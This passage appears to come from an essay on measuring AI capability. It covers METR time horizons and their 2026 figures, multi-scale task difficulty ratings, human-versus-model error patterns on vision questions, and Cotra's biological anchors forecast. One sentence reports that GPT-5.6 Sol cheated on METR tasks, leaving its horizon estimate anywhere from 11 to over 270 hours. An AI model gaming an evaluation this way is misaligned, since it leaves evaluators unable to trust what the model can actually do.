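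How long a task takes people also predicts an AI's average performance better than its result on a particular task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length determined which tasks it could do.

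The time a task takes humans predicts AI success best in software, the kind of work for which METR designed the measure. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and that another team found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

#### The 2026 figures

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon:

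| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this task set. Cheating added to the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It didn't regard any of these figures as robust.

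In November 2026 METR published results with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The METR report also concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

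Models did less well on tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time people need for a task predicts models' success better on work that a computer can check, such as code, perhaps because developers can train models heavily on such work.

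The human times have weaknesses too. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The people also started each task without background knowledge, like a new employee, so someone already familiar with the project might be much faster. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who had failed at the tasks raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

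The trend has been useful for forecasting but has led to underestimates. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used it to forecast a longest horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her range. Her forecast was too low because AI improved faster than the earlier trend, which is a separate matter from whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

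### Rating what a task demands

A single measure of difficulty, such as how long a task takes a person, doesn't show why the task is hard. Copying out a long table and proving a short theorem might both take an hour, but they require different abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) therefore rates each task on several scales based on general capabilities that are meaningful to people.

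*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the resulting collection, ADeLe, which contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Each question has ratings on 18 scales, which cover the reasoning and knowledge needed to answer it. A rating of 0 means the question makes almost no demand of that kind, and the scale continues past 5 for demands beyond the hardest example in the instructions.

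Suppose a model usually succeeds on questions that need up to level 4 in specialist knowledge but only up to level 2 in logical reasoning (these ratings are invented). It should be able to answer a new law question rated 3 for knowledge and 1 for reasoning, but not a logic puzzle rated 0 for knowledge and 4 for reasoning, even if people find the puzzle easier. The researchers used ratings of this kind to build a separate program that predicts whether a model will answer correctly. It predicted well on questions it hadn't seen, including those from new tasks and benchmarks.

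This is good evidence against the charge that the measure is circular by definition, at least for these abilities. AI systems could have done as well on four-hour programming tasks as on four-minute ones, and the low correlation on videos shows that a human measure can fail this kind of check. A measure that predicts results nobody used in fitting it must contain some information about AI.

Successful predictions on unseen tasks also partly answer the extrapolator's circle. Researchers must still study the AI first, but only on some tasks, and the ratings then help them predict its performance on the others. This doesn't help with systems that nobody has built yet.

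### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that AI will combine superhuman skill in some areas with errors that few humans would make. They expect this mixture even within a single area. They argue that a system built so differently from a brain will usually reach the same answers by different routes, and so will make different mistakes. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that people lack general intelligence.

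This prediction seems to conflict with how well the time people need for a task has predicted AI performance, because a really strange intelligence wouldn't find tasks harder just because they take people longer. Both can be true if human difficulty predicts AI difficulty well within some areas, such as programming, but poorly when we compare different areas.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide a good test in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote questions that need no expertise, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of a group of leading models had failed it at least once and at least three out of four people had solved it. They then wrote three variations on each question and tested 18 models on the resulting 136 families of four.

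The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also worked out how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Much of that drop is a matter of arithmetic. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time and its errors were independent, it would get sixteen in a row only

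0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the time. The real figures are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Nobody gave people the same ordeal. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, which would give about 21% by the same calculation, although their errors would presumably cluster too. So the result shows that a single score can hide unreliability, but it doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people.

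The stronger evidence of strangeness is in which questions people and models got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Before dropping the questions that people found hard, Kelly and colleagues compared accuracy across 19 types of question:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest broad category | Mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%) | Vision (83%) |
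| Easiest broad category | Vision (84%) | Mathematics and step-by-step procedures (98%) |

The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the rankings are comparable. Across the 19 types, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, so the types people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Even among the final questions, models did slightly worse on those that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that only three had (93%).

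The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions probably exaggerates the reversal. Suppose that questions that are harder for people are usually harder for AI too. If a researcher keeps only questions that look easy to people and that some model has failed, this removes most of the questions that fit the pattern, and the rest can show no relationship or a negative one. The exam is therefore good evidence that models fail some questions people find easy, but not that human difficulty is generally a bad predictor of AI difficulty.

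Other tests show the same weakness in vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting separate regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 out of 85 (10.6%). *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer.

Millière and Rathkopf's warning about side demands applies here, since a model that miscounts the mugs because it can't make out the steam may still be good at counting. Lack of time to think doesn't seem to be the problem. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42.4 percentage points on mathematics and step-by-step procedures but by only 3.1 on vision, which suggests a real gap in perception.

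Another, less strange kind of error made up 8% of the wrong answers. In these, the model solved the familiar version of a riddle without noticing that a detail had changed, or accepted a false assumption in the question. People also make these mistakes. Three of the four people who tried a question about an event that never happened answered with the name of a real treaty.

The pattern may change, since developers can work on a weakness once they know about it. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% for consistency on vision and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%, while Claude Fable went from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. But a forecaster in 2020 who ranked tasks by how hard people find them would not have expected AI to prove new results about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 2026 while still having trouble counting mugs.

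### The brain as an anchor

The most ambitious forecast to use humans as a reference point was Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which she wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and guessed that an AI with comparable abilities would need about ten times as many to run.

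The harder question was how much computing it would take to train such a system. Cotra considered several answers. A person reaches adulthood in very roughly a billion seconds, so one anchor was the computing that a brain does in that time:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

Another anchor was all the computing our ancestors' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41. The two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, and the choice between them depends on whether training an AI is more like raising a child or evolving a species. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which started from the size of the brain and used the behaviour of existing neural networks to estimate how much training a system of that size would need. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much developers would spend and how quickly their methods would improve.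 Her median date was about 2050.

That now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a reading of a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, still credits the report with getting a lot right. It recognised that larger models with more computing would drive progress, predicted the AI boom, and introduced the idea of time horizons. Alexander thinks the main mistake was the estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Cotra relied on the only study available at the time, and its estimate was far too low.

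If so, the human anchor wasn't mainly to blame. The wrong date alone couldn't have established this, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Suppose that in 2020 the required computing was 2^30 times what anyone could afford. If affordable computing doubles every d years and better methods halve the requirement every h years, the wait is

30 / (1/d + 1/h) years.

With d = 2 and h = 3, the wait is 36 years, which gives 2056. If methods improve three times as fast, so that h = 1, the wait is 20 years, which gives 2040. Keeping h = 3 but assuming the original requirement was about 10,000 times too high also gives 2040. Someone who knew only that the forecast was 16 years too late couldn't tell which mistake was responsible. Alexander's diagnosis depends on later, separate evidence about how fast methods have improved.

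That evidence doesn't show that the brain estimate was right. In 2022, when Cotra moved her median forecast up to about 2040, she changed several other parts of the model, so more than one input was open to doubt. An error in the brain estimate also matters less when progress is fast. In the example, overestimating the requirement by a factor of 100 makes the forecast date about eight years later at the slower rate of improvement, but only about four and a half years later at the faster one.
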